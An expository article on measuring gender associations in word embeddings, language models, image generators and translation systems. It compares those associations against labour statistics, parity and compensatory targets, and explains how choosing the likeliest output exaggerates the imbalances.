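# Whether gender associations in AI models should match real statistics or an ideal of equality

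## What a gender association in a model is, and what it could be matched to

Gender associations in AI models are measurable tendencies to link a word, role or image with women or with men. Models learn them from text and pictures made by people, in which nurses are mostly women and engineers mostly men. Most of the research concerns occupations, where a model's output can be compared with government labour statistics on the actual share of women and men in each job. It is not obvious that the output should match those statistics. A model could also show women and men equally often, or deliberately favour whichever gender is underrepresented in a job. People who call a model "biased" often have one of these standards in mind without naming it.

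### "A nurse" in three kinds of system

The simplest system is a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers, or vector. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) examines an embedding with 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each. A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

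Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that vectors had only two numbers, with "she" at (1, 0), "he" at (0, 1) and "nurse" at (4, 3). The cosine similarity of "nurse" to "she" is then 0.8 and to "he" 0.6. The difference, 0.2 on the female side, is the gender association of the word. Real measurements use several words for each gender, because a single word has stray meanings that add noise. For a word w, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues take eight female words (she, woman, sister and so on) and eight male ones, and compute

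association(w) = average cosine of w with the female words − average cosine of w with the male words.

For comparisons with labour statistics, they also divide the result by the spread of the sixteen cosines. "Nurse" is one of the fifty occupation words they scored this way.

These links form automatically during training, which uses a very large body of text (840 billion words and word-like units, in this case). Training adjusts the vectors until the similarity of any two reflects how often the words occur near each other. If "nurse" often appears near "she" and "her", its vector ends up nearer to theirs, even if no sentence in the text states that nurses are women.

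A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "The nurse was late because", it gives different probabilities to "she", "he" and "they", and these differences are the gender association. Training raises the probability of the word that came next in each passage, so if "she" usually followed "nurse" in the training text, "she" becomes the likely continuation. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on preferences between answers, which changes the probabilities again.

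One way to measure the result is to have the model write text and count the genders that appear in it. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) did this with 22 language models, which completed neutral sentences about occupations. For jobs held mostly by women, several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote "she" in over 45 per cent of completions and "he" in under 4 per cent. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 write short stories about a worker whose gender the prompt didn't specify. They used a second model to work out the character's gender from names, titles and pronouns. The odds that the character was a woman (the chance of a woman divided by the chance of a man) were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist. For a carpenter, the odds were less than a hundredth of those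 for an artist.

An image generator learns from pictures with captions. It starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. If most training pictures captioned "nurse" show women, the word makes the result more likely to show a woman. The association here is the share of generated pictures that show a woman. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six generators that anyone can download for "a portrait of a nurse", made 100 pictures with each, and sorted them by hand. All 600 showed women. They also tried adding "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic" or "beautiful" before "portrait", and none of the 3,000 pictures in the full set showed a man.

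Even a share can be hard to count. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, also made 100 pictures of nurses with each of four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, and report only 58 to 65 per cent women. One version, SDXL, appears in both studies, with 60 per cent women in theirs and 100 per cent in the other. The prompts differed somewhat and so did the picture size, but the more likely cause is the counting, which Gupta and Brown left to an automatic face classifier built for real photographs. They checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the classifier on 48. However, a random 50 from a set covering twenty occupations would include only two or three nurses, too few to show whether the classifier often mislabels female nurses as men. For this prompt, the other study's hand count deserves more trust.

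### Three targets for one occupation

In 2025 the United States had about 3.5 million registered nurses, of whom 87.3 per cent were women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. A model should use that percentage differently under each of three standards.

Under the statistical target, a model's associations or outputs should match the actual shares of women and men. Under the parity target, women and men should appear equally often, whatever the actual shares. Under the compensatory target, the under-represented gender should appear more often than the other, to compensate. Men are under-represented in nursing, so a model that met the compensatory target would present most nurses as men.

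| Target | Women in 100 pictures of a nurse | "She" as a share of all uses of "she" or "he" | Vector for "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 87 | 87 per cent | Closer to the female words, by as much as the share of women would predict |
| Parity | 50 | 50 per cent | Equally close to both sets of words |
| Compensatory | Fewer than 50 | Below 50 per cent | Closer to the male words |

The last column is vaguer than the others because no particular cosine value means "87 per cent women". An embedding can match the statistics only in the sense that its scores rise and fall with the real share of women across many occupations.

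The compensatory target has a different gap, since it specifies which gender to favour but not by how much. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, illustrate the three positions with a request for ten pictures of chief executives. Labour statistics would give one woman, parity five, and affirmative action all ten. Ten is the extreme case of the compensatory target, and six would also meet it. They call the three targets proportional, uniform and substantive equality respectively, though some legal scholars use "substantive equality" for something other than preferential treatment.

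Matching a model's gender associations to real statistics requires first choosing which population to count. The choice makes little difference for nurses, because licensed practical nurses, a separate category in the official figures, are also mostly women, at 89.9 per cent. It matters more for chief executives, since one woman in ten fits the heads of the 500 largest American companies, but the 2023 official figure for chief executives in general, which Gupta and Brown use, is 31 per cent, or about three in ten. The difference is larger still for "cleaner". Janitors and building cleaners were 36.2 per cent women in 2025, while maids and housekeeping cleaners were 86.4 per cent, and the word alone doesn't show which group a user wants to see. These figures are also all American, and each covers a single year, so someone has to choose the country and year too.

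Researchers compare models against different targets. Reviewing studies of image generators, Richter and colleagues find that one group treats labour statistics as the truth and any deviation as unfair. Another group measures the distance from an even split, often for things like facial expression where no official figures exist. Deliberate over-representation is more often proposed, for instance in advertising, than used as a standard for evaluating models. Richter and colleagues add that studies rarely defend their choice of target. Two teams could therefore test the same generator, find 87 women among 100 nurses, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fair.

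### Leaving gender unstated

When a nurse's gender is unknown, a model can write "they" or avoid pronouns, as a human writer can. None of the three proportions then applies, because there are no gendered pronouns to count. Some language models already tend to use "they" for some jobs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) includes a table of favoured pronouns in which certain models default to "they" for "manager", while others default to "he" or "she".

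Machine translation can add a gender that the original text leaves unspecified. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for he, she and it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported that in 2016 Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." When they ran all fifty of their occupation words through it, the association scores of the word vectors almost perfectly predicted which pronoun it produced.

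*ProText* (2026), a test of how models handle gender in longer texts, found that newer systems rarely changed a gender the text had made explicit (under 5 per cent of cases). But where the text used "they" or no pronoun, they still often added a gendered pronoun that followed the stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse or "he" for a doctor. So leaving gender out is a target developers have to aim for, like the others.

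How fully a model can leave gender out depends on the system. In an embedding, leaving gender out is the same as parity, because a word with no gender association lies equally close to both sets of gendered words. In pictures of people, it is barely possible. Vandewiele and colleagues classified 15,000 generated hospital staff and found none who looked androgynous. A generator could show a nurse from behind, or only the hands, but a user who asks for a portrait wants a face, and viewers will usually read a face as a man's or a woman's.

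### Three senses of "bias"

Much of the disagreement over gender in AI comes from one word doing three jobs.

In machine learning, "bias" can mean any regularity that a system has learned and applies to new cases, so a system with no bias in this sense would have learned nothing. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use the word this way and regard such bias as a precondition of intelligence. Their harmless opening example is that names of flowers lie closer to pleasant words in the embedding than names of insects do.

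"Bias" can also mean a departure from the facts. Gupta and Brown measure bias in this sense by subtracting the official share of women in a job from the share in the pictures. An association that matches the real share has no bias of this kind. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call such an association "veridical".

Bias can also mean harmful prejudice. In The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI*, Yennie Jun uses the word for "unequal, unfavorable, and unfair treatment of one group over another". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reserve the term "prejudice" for this and claim that only its bad consequences distinguish it from other learned regularities. If they are right, no one can identify prejudice from the vectors alone, without also knowing what the system is for and whom it affects.

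The senses of bias give different results for nurses. A set of 100 pictures with 87 women reflects a learned regularity and matches the statistics, but whether it harms anyone is open to argument. A set with 50 women is off by 37 percentage points, while the all-female sets from the six generators are off by only 13. If bias means distance from the statistics, the all-female sets are therefore less biased than an even split. Many people would find that conclusion absurd because those sets show no male nurses, so they are presumably objecting to something other than the distance.

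The same association can be a prejudice in one use and information in another. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine one program that judges job applicants and another that reads old job advertisements to estimate whether men or women did the work. A link between "nurse" and "she" would make the first program unfair to a man applying for a nursing job, however accurate the link is statistically, but the second program needs that link to make its estimate.

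Measuring how far a model departs from real statistics also doesn't commit anyone to the view that it should match them. Gadhia and colleagues compare OLMo 3 with the 2025 labour statistics throughout, and find that the model makes characters female more often than women's real share of the workforce would suggest, except in the most male-dominated jobs. They state that the statistics are a reference point and that they do not think models should have to match them.

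### Two questions

It is an open question which target is right, and whether one target can be right for every task. Jun describes a choice between models that reflect the world with its existing biases and models that present an ideally fair world, and she sees problems with both. A model of the first kind may show every chief executive as a white man. Google's Gemini, an example of the second kind, generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers in 2024. Public opinion gives some guidance. Richter and colleagues found that American users mostly want pictures to match what they believe the real shares to be, but what people prefer may not be fair.

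The other question is whether corrections work as their developers claim. Developers have tried to weaken gender associations by editing word vectors to remove the part that encodes gender, by further training, and by adding instructions to a user's prompt. Any of these can improve a test score while the association remains in places the test doesn't measure. Experiments can check whether a correction works without settling which target is right. For example, a method that reliably cut the number of female nurses in a model's output from 100 to 50 would work as a correction even if 50 were the wrong target.

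## How closely models' associations follow labour statistics

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that the gender associations of occupation words closely match women's actual share of those jobs in the United States. Later work suggests that the match is looser, and that models' associations follow what people believe about jobs more closely than they follow who does them.

### The factual association test

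Caliskan-Islam and colleagues designed their test to check whether word vectors carry information about a measurable fact, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. Each occupation word w gets a score, which is its association with the female rather than the male words, adjusted for spread:

score(w) = association(w) ÷ standard deviation of w's cosines with all sixteen gendered words

The score divides the difference between the female and male cosines by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose a word has a cosine of 0.31 with every female word and 0.29 with every male word. The difference is only 0.02, but the standard deviation is 0.01, so the score is 2, the highest possible. A word with cosines of 0.6 and 0.2 also scores 2. The score therefore depends on how cleanly the female and male cosines separate, and little on the size of the gap between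 them.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues then fitted a straight line to predict the share of women in each job from the job's score, using American labour statistics for 2015. The embedding has vectors only for single words, so they shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped any title they couldn't shorten. Across 50 occupation words, the correlation between score and share was 0.90. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no straight-line trend. The same test on 50 first names that both women and men have, such as Kelly and Jamie, gave a correlation of 0.84 with 1990 census data.

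A British comparison found a much weaker match. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupation words with official UK employment figures and found a correlation of 0.57, though it later gives the figure as 53 per cent. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so that share fell from 81 per cent to about a third. The source text and the lists of gendered words differed as well as the country. The vectors came from Wikipedia and international newswire, which are not a representative sample of British English. "Secretary" also ranked among the most male occupations, probably because news agencies write more about secretaries of state than about office staff.

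The result also depends on the measure, even when the text and country stay the same. In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) built several kinds of word vectors from one copy of English Wikipedia and compared them with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.70, depending on the measure and on which of two lists of occupations they used. The highest came from estimating how often a job appears near words like "she", instead of comparing whole vectors. Whole vectors for "nurse" and "she" are similar partly because both words appear near "midwife" and "matron", which carry other meanings besides gender. However, they judged each measure by how well it matched the labour statistics, on the assumption that text mirrors the workforce, so the 0.70 correlation can't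 also be used as evidence for that assumption.

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) found a relationship equivalent to a correlation of about 0.68 for American jobs, using vectors from Google News. The well-known 0.90 is the highest of these figures and is not typical.

### Why correlation is not calibration

Suppose five jobs have 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent women, and a model portrays them as having 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 per cent. The correlation is 0.98, even though the model shows no women in the first job and no men in the last. A model that added ten percentage points to women's share in every job would have a correlation of 1.

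The statistical target requires calibration, which means that if a job is 70 per cent women, about 70 per cent of the people the model portrays in it should be women. Correlation only measures how closely the model's figures and the real ones fit a straight line, whatever its slope or height. It therefore can't detect when a model ranks jobs correctly but exaggerates the gender imbalance in each.

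Word embeddings are hard to test for calibration because they give cosines rather than percentages. Garg and colleagues found that occupations close to an even split had no measurable gender association. They took this as a sign that the associations were right in size as well as direction, but the exaggerating model above also gets the 50 per cent job exactly right and is wrong only about the other jobs.

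Chatbots are easier to test because they can generate profiles of people, whose genders can then be counted. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, and compared the genders with the official figures for 2023. The models tended to understate women's share in jobs with few women and overstate it in jobs with many, which produced an S-shaped curve when the real and generated shares were plotted together. In the typical occupation, the more common gender made up 100 per cent of profiles from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99 per cent from GPT-4 and 89 per cent from Gemini 2.5.

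In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the model also got the majority gender wrong, and in 20 of those it made most of the profiles women. Chefs are 23 per cent women in the official data, but all four models made most of them women. Gemini made 85 per cent of software developers women, compared with 20 per cent in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues link this to Google's efforts to make its output more diverse.

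The estimates of the average skew towards or away from women are harder to trust than the shape of the curve. Women are under-represented by 6.1 points at the median occupation when all four models are pooled, but three of the four models individually over-represent them by 7 to 11 points.

### Scoring ten models against two targets

In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) tried to use one method to measure how far models' associations are from parity and from the statistics. They tested ten models of an older type, which fill in a missing word. Given a sentence about someone who works as a carpenter, with the person left blank, such a model assigns a probability to "she", "the uncle", "the sisters" and so on. They averaged these probabilities over 28 gendered words and six ways of saying that someone has a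 job, which gave each occupation a female and a male percentage.

They then computed two scores. The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's figures fall between 45 and 55 per cent for each gender, whatever the real shares are. The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model puts in the same class as official data do: over 55 per cent women, over 55 per cent men, or balanced. They scored the English models twice, once against British data and once against American. The last three columns below split the descriptive score by class and add up to it, apart from rounding.

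| Model | Official data | Normative | Descriptive | Balanced jobs right | Female-dominated jobs right | Male-dominated jobs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | Norway | 16.23 | 39.31 | 1.46 | 22.34 | 15.50 |
| NorBERT2 | Norway | 3.17 | 34.67 | 0.24 | 33.57 | 0.85 |
| NB-BERT | Norway | 18.55 | 36.50 | 1.46 | 23.68 | 11.35 |
| NB-BERT Large | Norway | 11.35 | 40.90 | 0.12 | 33.82 | 6.95 |
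| BERT | UK | 18.05 | 35.33 | 1.54 | 33.02 | 0.77 |
| BERT Large | UK | 13.73 | 40.43 | 1.23 | 31.63 | 7.56 |
| RoBERTa | UK | 0.15 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 34.56 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa Large | UK | 0.00 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 34.56 | 0.00 |
| BERT | US | 17.25 | 43.29 | 2.39 | 39.93 | 0.95 |
| BERT Large | US | 12.46 | 48.88 | 1.75 | 40.09 | 7.02 |
| RoBERTa | US | 0.15 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 42.81 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa Large | US | 0.31 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 42.81 | 0.00 |
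| CamemBERT | France | 10.46 | 34.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.10 |
| BARThez | France | 6.45 | 37.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 37.08 |

Touileb and colleagues call most of the descriptive scores adequate. That seems generous, because picking one of the three classes at random would be right about 33 per cent of the time, and several models barely beat that.

RoBERTa Large, tested on British data, put no occupation in the balanced band and got no male-dominated occupation right, so it must have classed every male-dominated job as female, including bricklayer and roofer. Its descriptive score was still 34.56, because labelling nearly every job female gives the right result for female-dominated jobs. The two French models made the opposite mistake and were right only about male-dominated jobs.

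The descriptive score also doesn't penalise exaggeration. A job with 56 per cent women and a job with 99 per cent are in the same class, so a model that portrays both as entirely female is scored as correct on both. The two scores conflict by design. A model that put every job in the balanced band would have a perfect normative score, but its descriptive score would be no higher than the share of jobs that are balanced.

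### Following the statistics or the stereotypes

Stereotypes about jobs overlap heavily with the facts, so a model could match the statistics by absorbing what people believe. To try to separate the two, Garg and colleagues compared the associations in the Google News vectors with the real shares of men and women in each occupation, and with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. The ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the associations, and the real shares for 41 per cent.

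A single regression then included both people's ratings of the jobs and the real shares of women in them, and estimated what each adds once the other is known. The ratings remained strongly significant and the real shares did not. Where a job's vector was more female than its workforce would predict, people's ratings tended to be too (a correlation of 0.65).

The facts may still have an influence of their own. When a regression includes two overlapping predictors, the one measured with less error tends to show the stronger effect. This favoured the ratings, because the raters judged the occupation word itself, while the official share belongs to a census category that may fit the word badly. If the category for "secretary" covers different people from those the word brings to mind, the vector and the ratings will both differ from the official share in the same direction. This mismatch could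 therefore produce part of both results.

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four chatbots from that year and reached a similar conclusion. They gave the models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They used fifteen sentence patterns, each pairing a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, and varied the pronoun and the order of the jobs. The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5 per cent of the time. On average, they were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the male one when it was "he". When the two people had names like John and Mary, the models followed the names 97 to 99 per cent of the time, even when this went against the stereotype.

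From the statistics alone, we would expect some preference for the nurse. About 87 per cent of American nurses are women, compared with 46 per cent of doctors, in the figures that van der Linden and colleagues use. If the nurse and the doctor are equally likely to be the one who is late, the chance that "she" is the nurse is 87 ÷ (87 + 46), or about 65 per cent. So choosing the nurse doesn't by itself show that a model relies on a stereotype.

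The order in which the models' choices rank the jobs is better evidence. Kotek and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For "he", the models' choices matched human ratings of the jobs (0.67) more closely than labour statistics (0.50). For "she", the figures were 0.49 and 0.46, a gap too small to show much.

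Newer models' answers can be close to local people's beliefs about who does which work. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks. They also tested eight models, including GPT-5.1. When they put the survey question to the models directly, the five general-purpose models' answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with local people's answers.

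But when they asked for a film, podcast or video about someone in the same role, the correlation fell by about 0.23 across the eight models, and the characters shifted towards male by 0.72 on a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female). The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller for the same countries when the prompts were in English. The share of men in the generated media was close to the roughly 75 per cent reported in studies of film and television. So a model can give an answer close to local opinion but write a script that is more like existing films.

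The OLMo 3 stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected leaned female in most jobs, so this male skew is not universal. The survey is less useful for separating belief from fact in the United States, where people's answers correlated at 0.95 with official shares, though only 30 Americans took part.

### What people leave out of writing

One reason models depart from the statistics is that text is a poor record of the workforce. Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers will assume, a pattern known as reporting bias. For example, the phrase "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse", although far more nurses are women than men.

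Suppose a text mentions 870 female nurses and 130 male ones. If writers add "male" for one man in five and "female" for one woman in a hundred, "male nurse" will appear 26 times and "female nurse" about 9 times. Someone who counted only those phrases would wrongly conclude that about three quarters of the nurses are men.

Pronouns probably limit this problem. A writer can leave out "female", but anyone who writes a few sentences about a particular nurse will usually need "she" or "he", whether or not the nurse's gender is surprising. Labelling exceptions would also make jobs look less divided by gender than they are, so it can't explain why chatbots' profiles exaggerate the divide.

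Other writing habits make text skew male for most occupations. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined Dolma, the text collection behind the first OLMo models. The study sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations leaned female. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8 per cent, which is below women's actual share of nursing. This may be partly because people write about men more often. Thaler and colleagues cite a finding that women are the subjects of fewer than 18 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies.

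Male words are also less informative than female ones, because writers often use them for people in general. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly 54 job titles were associated with nearby male and female words in about 90 million words of Wikipedia. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with labour statistics was 0.23 for female words, 0.12 for male words and 0.33 for the difference between the two. The word vectors of a small language model trained on the same text reached about 0.40, so the model must have picked up clues to gender that these simple counts miss.

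### Which statistic?

The comparisons so far have mostly used American figures from a single year. English is spoken in many countries, so an English-language model has no single national workforce to match. Choosing different figures can change the verdict on a model. In the table above, BERT Large scores 48.88 on American data and 40.43 on British data.

The same job can have opposite gender associations in different countries. In the survey by Kazemi and colleagues, Americans strongly associated "secretary" with women, while Indians associated it with men. A chatbot that always made secretaries female would be roughly right in the United States but wrong in India.

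Official figures can also be wrong. Indians' perceptions of the gender balance in twelve occupations had a correlation of 0.42 with their country's labour survey. For five formal jobs, such as doctor and teacher, the correlation was 0.89. The disagreement was mostly about informal work, where labour surveys are known to under-count women. For informal jobs, a model that differs from the official figures may be closer to the truth.

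Job titles can be hard to match to labour statistics, even within one country. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of a "cleaner" with a reference of 46 per cent women, which averages janitors (about 29 per cent in their figures) and maids (about 89 per cent) and fits neither group. The image generators showed 8 to 20 per cent women. The highest of these results is 26 points below the average, 9 points below the figure for janitors and 69 points below the figure for maids. Gadhia and colleagues had a similar problem with "scientist", which they matched to the whole official category of life, physical and social science occupations.

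The year of the labour statistics matters because text accumulates over decades while the workforce changes. Garg and colleagues also studied vectors from each decade between 1910 and 1990, and found that the average association of occupations with women changed along with women's actual share of those jobs. A model trained on both old and new writing will blend these periods, so there is no reason to expect its associations to match the latest official figures.

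Seniority matters most for chief executives. A generator that shows 10 women among 100 chief executives is about right for the 500 largest American companies but 21 points too low for chief executives in general. The text that models learn from is probably more about the first group, since the owner of a small firm may be a chief executive too but is unlikely to have a Wikipedia page. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that "billionaire", "banker" and "Lazard", an investment bank, pulled "CEO" towards the male side in Wikipedia.

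## How an accurate statistic becomes an exaggerated output

Van der Linden and colleagues found that when chatbots invent American workers, they exaggerate how far women and men are divided between jobs. Inaccurate estimates of who does each job could explain this, but a model with perfectly accurate estimates will also exaggerate the division if it gives one answer at a time and always chooses the most likely one.

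### Why the likeliest answer exaggerates

Suppose 60 per cent of the people in an occupation are men, and a system has to choose "he" or "she" for a worker without any other information about that person. If it always picks "he", the likelier pronoun, it is right 60 per cent of the time. If it samples in proportion, picking "he" at random in 60 per cent of cases, it is right only 52 per cent of the time, which is the sum of the men it correctly calls "he" (0.6 × 0.6) and the women it correctly calls "she" (0.4 × 0.4). Always picking "he" is therefore more accurate, but the output then refers to every worker as a man, although only 60 per cent are men.

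More generally, if p is the share of men and q is how often the system says "he", then

accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When p is 0.6, this equals 0.4 + 0.2q, which rises until q reaches 1. Rewarding a system for correct single answers therefore pushes it towards answering "he" every time, even if its estimate of the share is exactly right.

| Men in the occupation | Accuracy if it always says "he" | Accuracy if it samples | Men added by always saying "he" |
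|---|---|---|---|
| 51 per cent | 51 per cent | 50 per cent | 49 points |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 52 per cent | 40 points |
| 75 per cent | 75 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 25 points |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 82 per cent | 10 points |

The exaggeration is largest where it improves accuracy least. In a job that is 51 per cent men, always using "he" improves accuracy by about one percentage point but leaves out all the women, who are 49 per cent of the workers.

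The two methods also distribute their mistakes differently. Among 100 workers in the 60 per cent job, the system that always says "he" makes 40 mistakes, all of them about women. The system that samples makes 48 on average, half about women and half about men. A developer who counts only the total will therefore prefer the first system, even though it gets the pronoun wrong for every woman in the job.

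Language models don't have to exaggerate the statistics they learn. In basic training, a model's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose the next word is either "he" or "she", "he" follows with probability p, and the model gives "he" probability q. The average reward is then p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. A model trained perfectly on this reward would produce "he" 60 per cent of the time if "he" followed in 60 per cent of the training passages.

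The exaggeration can enter later, when the model turns its probabilities into text. Most language models have a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples words in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely word. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so 60 per cent becomes 69 and 90 per cent becomes 99. Plotted against the real shares, the results form an S-shaped curve like the one van der Linden and colleagues found. Training on people's preferences between answers may have a similar effect, since it also rewards answers one at a time. An S-shaped curve therefore doesn't show whether a model learned exaggerated associations or learned accurate ones and exaggerated them in its output.

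### Translating pronouns that have no gender

Machine translation is the clearest real case, because a translation system usually has to return one sentence. In the Turkish example, Google Translate used "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that it used "he" for most of their fifty occupations and "she" for about a quarter. The word vectors for those jobs were associated with women to varying degrees, but the translation had only two possible outcomes.

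Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 job titles from American labour statistics into simple sentences in twelve languages, such as Hungarian, Turkish and Malay, and used Google Translate to translate them into English. Female pronouns appeared in 11.8 per cent of the translations, while women's average share of the occupations was 35.9 per cent.

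That comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the 11.8 per cent is a share of all sentences, including those with a neutral pronoun and those where the researchers could not identify a pronoun. Among sentences with "he" or "she", about 17 per cent had "she", which is still less than half of women's share. Also, not all the source sentences were gender-neutral. One example uses the Hungarian "ápolónő" for "nurse", which ends in "nő", meaning "woman".

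Picking the likelier pronoun can't explain all of this result, because it should also make mostly female jobs entirely female. In healthcare support, where 87 per cent of American workers were women, Prates and colleagues found male pronouns in 44 per cent of sentences and female pronouns in only 25 per cent.

The rest of the explanation is probably the skew towards men in the text that such systems learn from. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a job are women, but writers use "she" for only 45 per cent of the people they mention in it. A translator that always picks the more likely pronoun will then use "he" every time. This turns a 15-point error in the text into a 60-point error in the output, which makes a mostly female job appear entirely male.

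Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, found errors of this kind. They used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences about 742 occupations, excluding job titles that reveal a gender, and checked whether each pronoun matched the occupation's majority gender in the Hungarian census. Google Translate used "he" for 67 per cent of the mostly female occupations and "she" for only 14 per cent of the mostly male ones. The pronouns also matched the census less closely than they matched a Hungarian survey of how masculine or feminine people think jobs are.

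These errors would be easy to miss in a total. In the 2018 audit, about 37 per cent of the gendered pronouns translated from Hungarian were female, compared with about 4 per cent from Turkish and Malay. The Hungarian figure was close to women's average share of the occupations, yet two years later the pronouns for individual jobs were often wrong.

### Two answers in place of one

In December 2018 Google Translate began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation in some cases, such as "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the same Turkish sentence. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) explained that the system had learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples and had previously returned only one translation, even when both versions were possible.

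The first version generated the masculine and feminine translations separately. In some languages, these often differed in more than gender, so it failed to show both for up to 40 per cent of eligible queries. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the replacement, which produces one translation, uses a second model to rewrite it with the other gender, and then checks that nothing else has changed. By Google's measure, this reduced bias by at least 90 per cent for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian.

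Offering both versions avoids the question of which proportion is right, but it works only for short texts. When Farkas and Németh ran their test in April 2020, the tool that translated whole documents still used one pronoun per sentence. A document about ten people of unstated gender would need 1,024 versions to cover every combination.

Language models now do much of this work, and they have the same problem. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 and several translation systems on sentences from six languages without gendered pronouns. In one Finnish example, the king is a Muslim, the queen is a Christian, and "he or she" is helpful and kind. The pronoun could refer to either of them, so no labour statistic favours "he" or "she". Even so, GPT-4 and Google Translate chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones in sentences about leadership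 and professional success. If a system always picks the likelier word, a very slight lean towards men is enough to produce a ratio like that.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested how fifteen AI systems translated 1,827 sentences about people's jobs from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. It compared the gender of each translated job title with employment figures for the Basque Country. For Spanish, the correlation was highest for GPT-5, at 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.

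All the systems favoured masculine forms. In the Basque Country, 96.5 per cent of housekeepers are women, but the Spanish translations used the masculine roughly 85 per cent of the time, about 24 times men's actual share. Nursing was the only job that several models consistently made mostly feminine, and the feminine forms exceeded women's real share by almost a fifth.

Two features of the audit may exaggerate the masculine skew. Spanish and French speakers use the masculine for a person whose gender they don't know, so a masculine job title is weaker evidence that the system has portrayed a man than an English "he" would be. Murillo and colleagues also ran several of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4, at a temperature of 0. That makes the results reproducible, but it forces those models to pick the most likely form every time. They might produce more feminine forms at the higher temperatures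 people normally use.

*ConGA* (2026) also found a masculine default in two language-model translators, this time working from English into a language that marks gender more heavily. When the English didn't specify a person's gender, masculine translations far outnumbered feminine ones.

### Amplification in pictures

Systems that label pictures usually have some evidence about gender, because the person is visible. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) still found that some of these systems amplify the gender imbalance in their training data. It studied structured models, which predict several connected labels together, such as what is happening in a picture and who is doing it.

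Suppose, as a simplified case, that two-thirds of the training pictures of cooking show women, and so do two-thirds of the new pictures that the system has to label. In half of the new pictures the cook's gender is obvious, and the system labels it correctly. In the other half the cook is blurred or facing away, so the system uses the likelier label, "woman", every time. Overall, it labels 83 per cent of the cooks as women. If the cooks were easier to see, the system would guess less often and exaggerate the statistic less.

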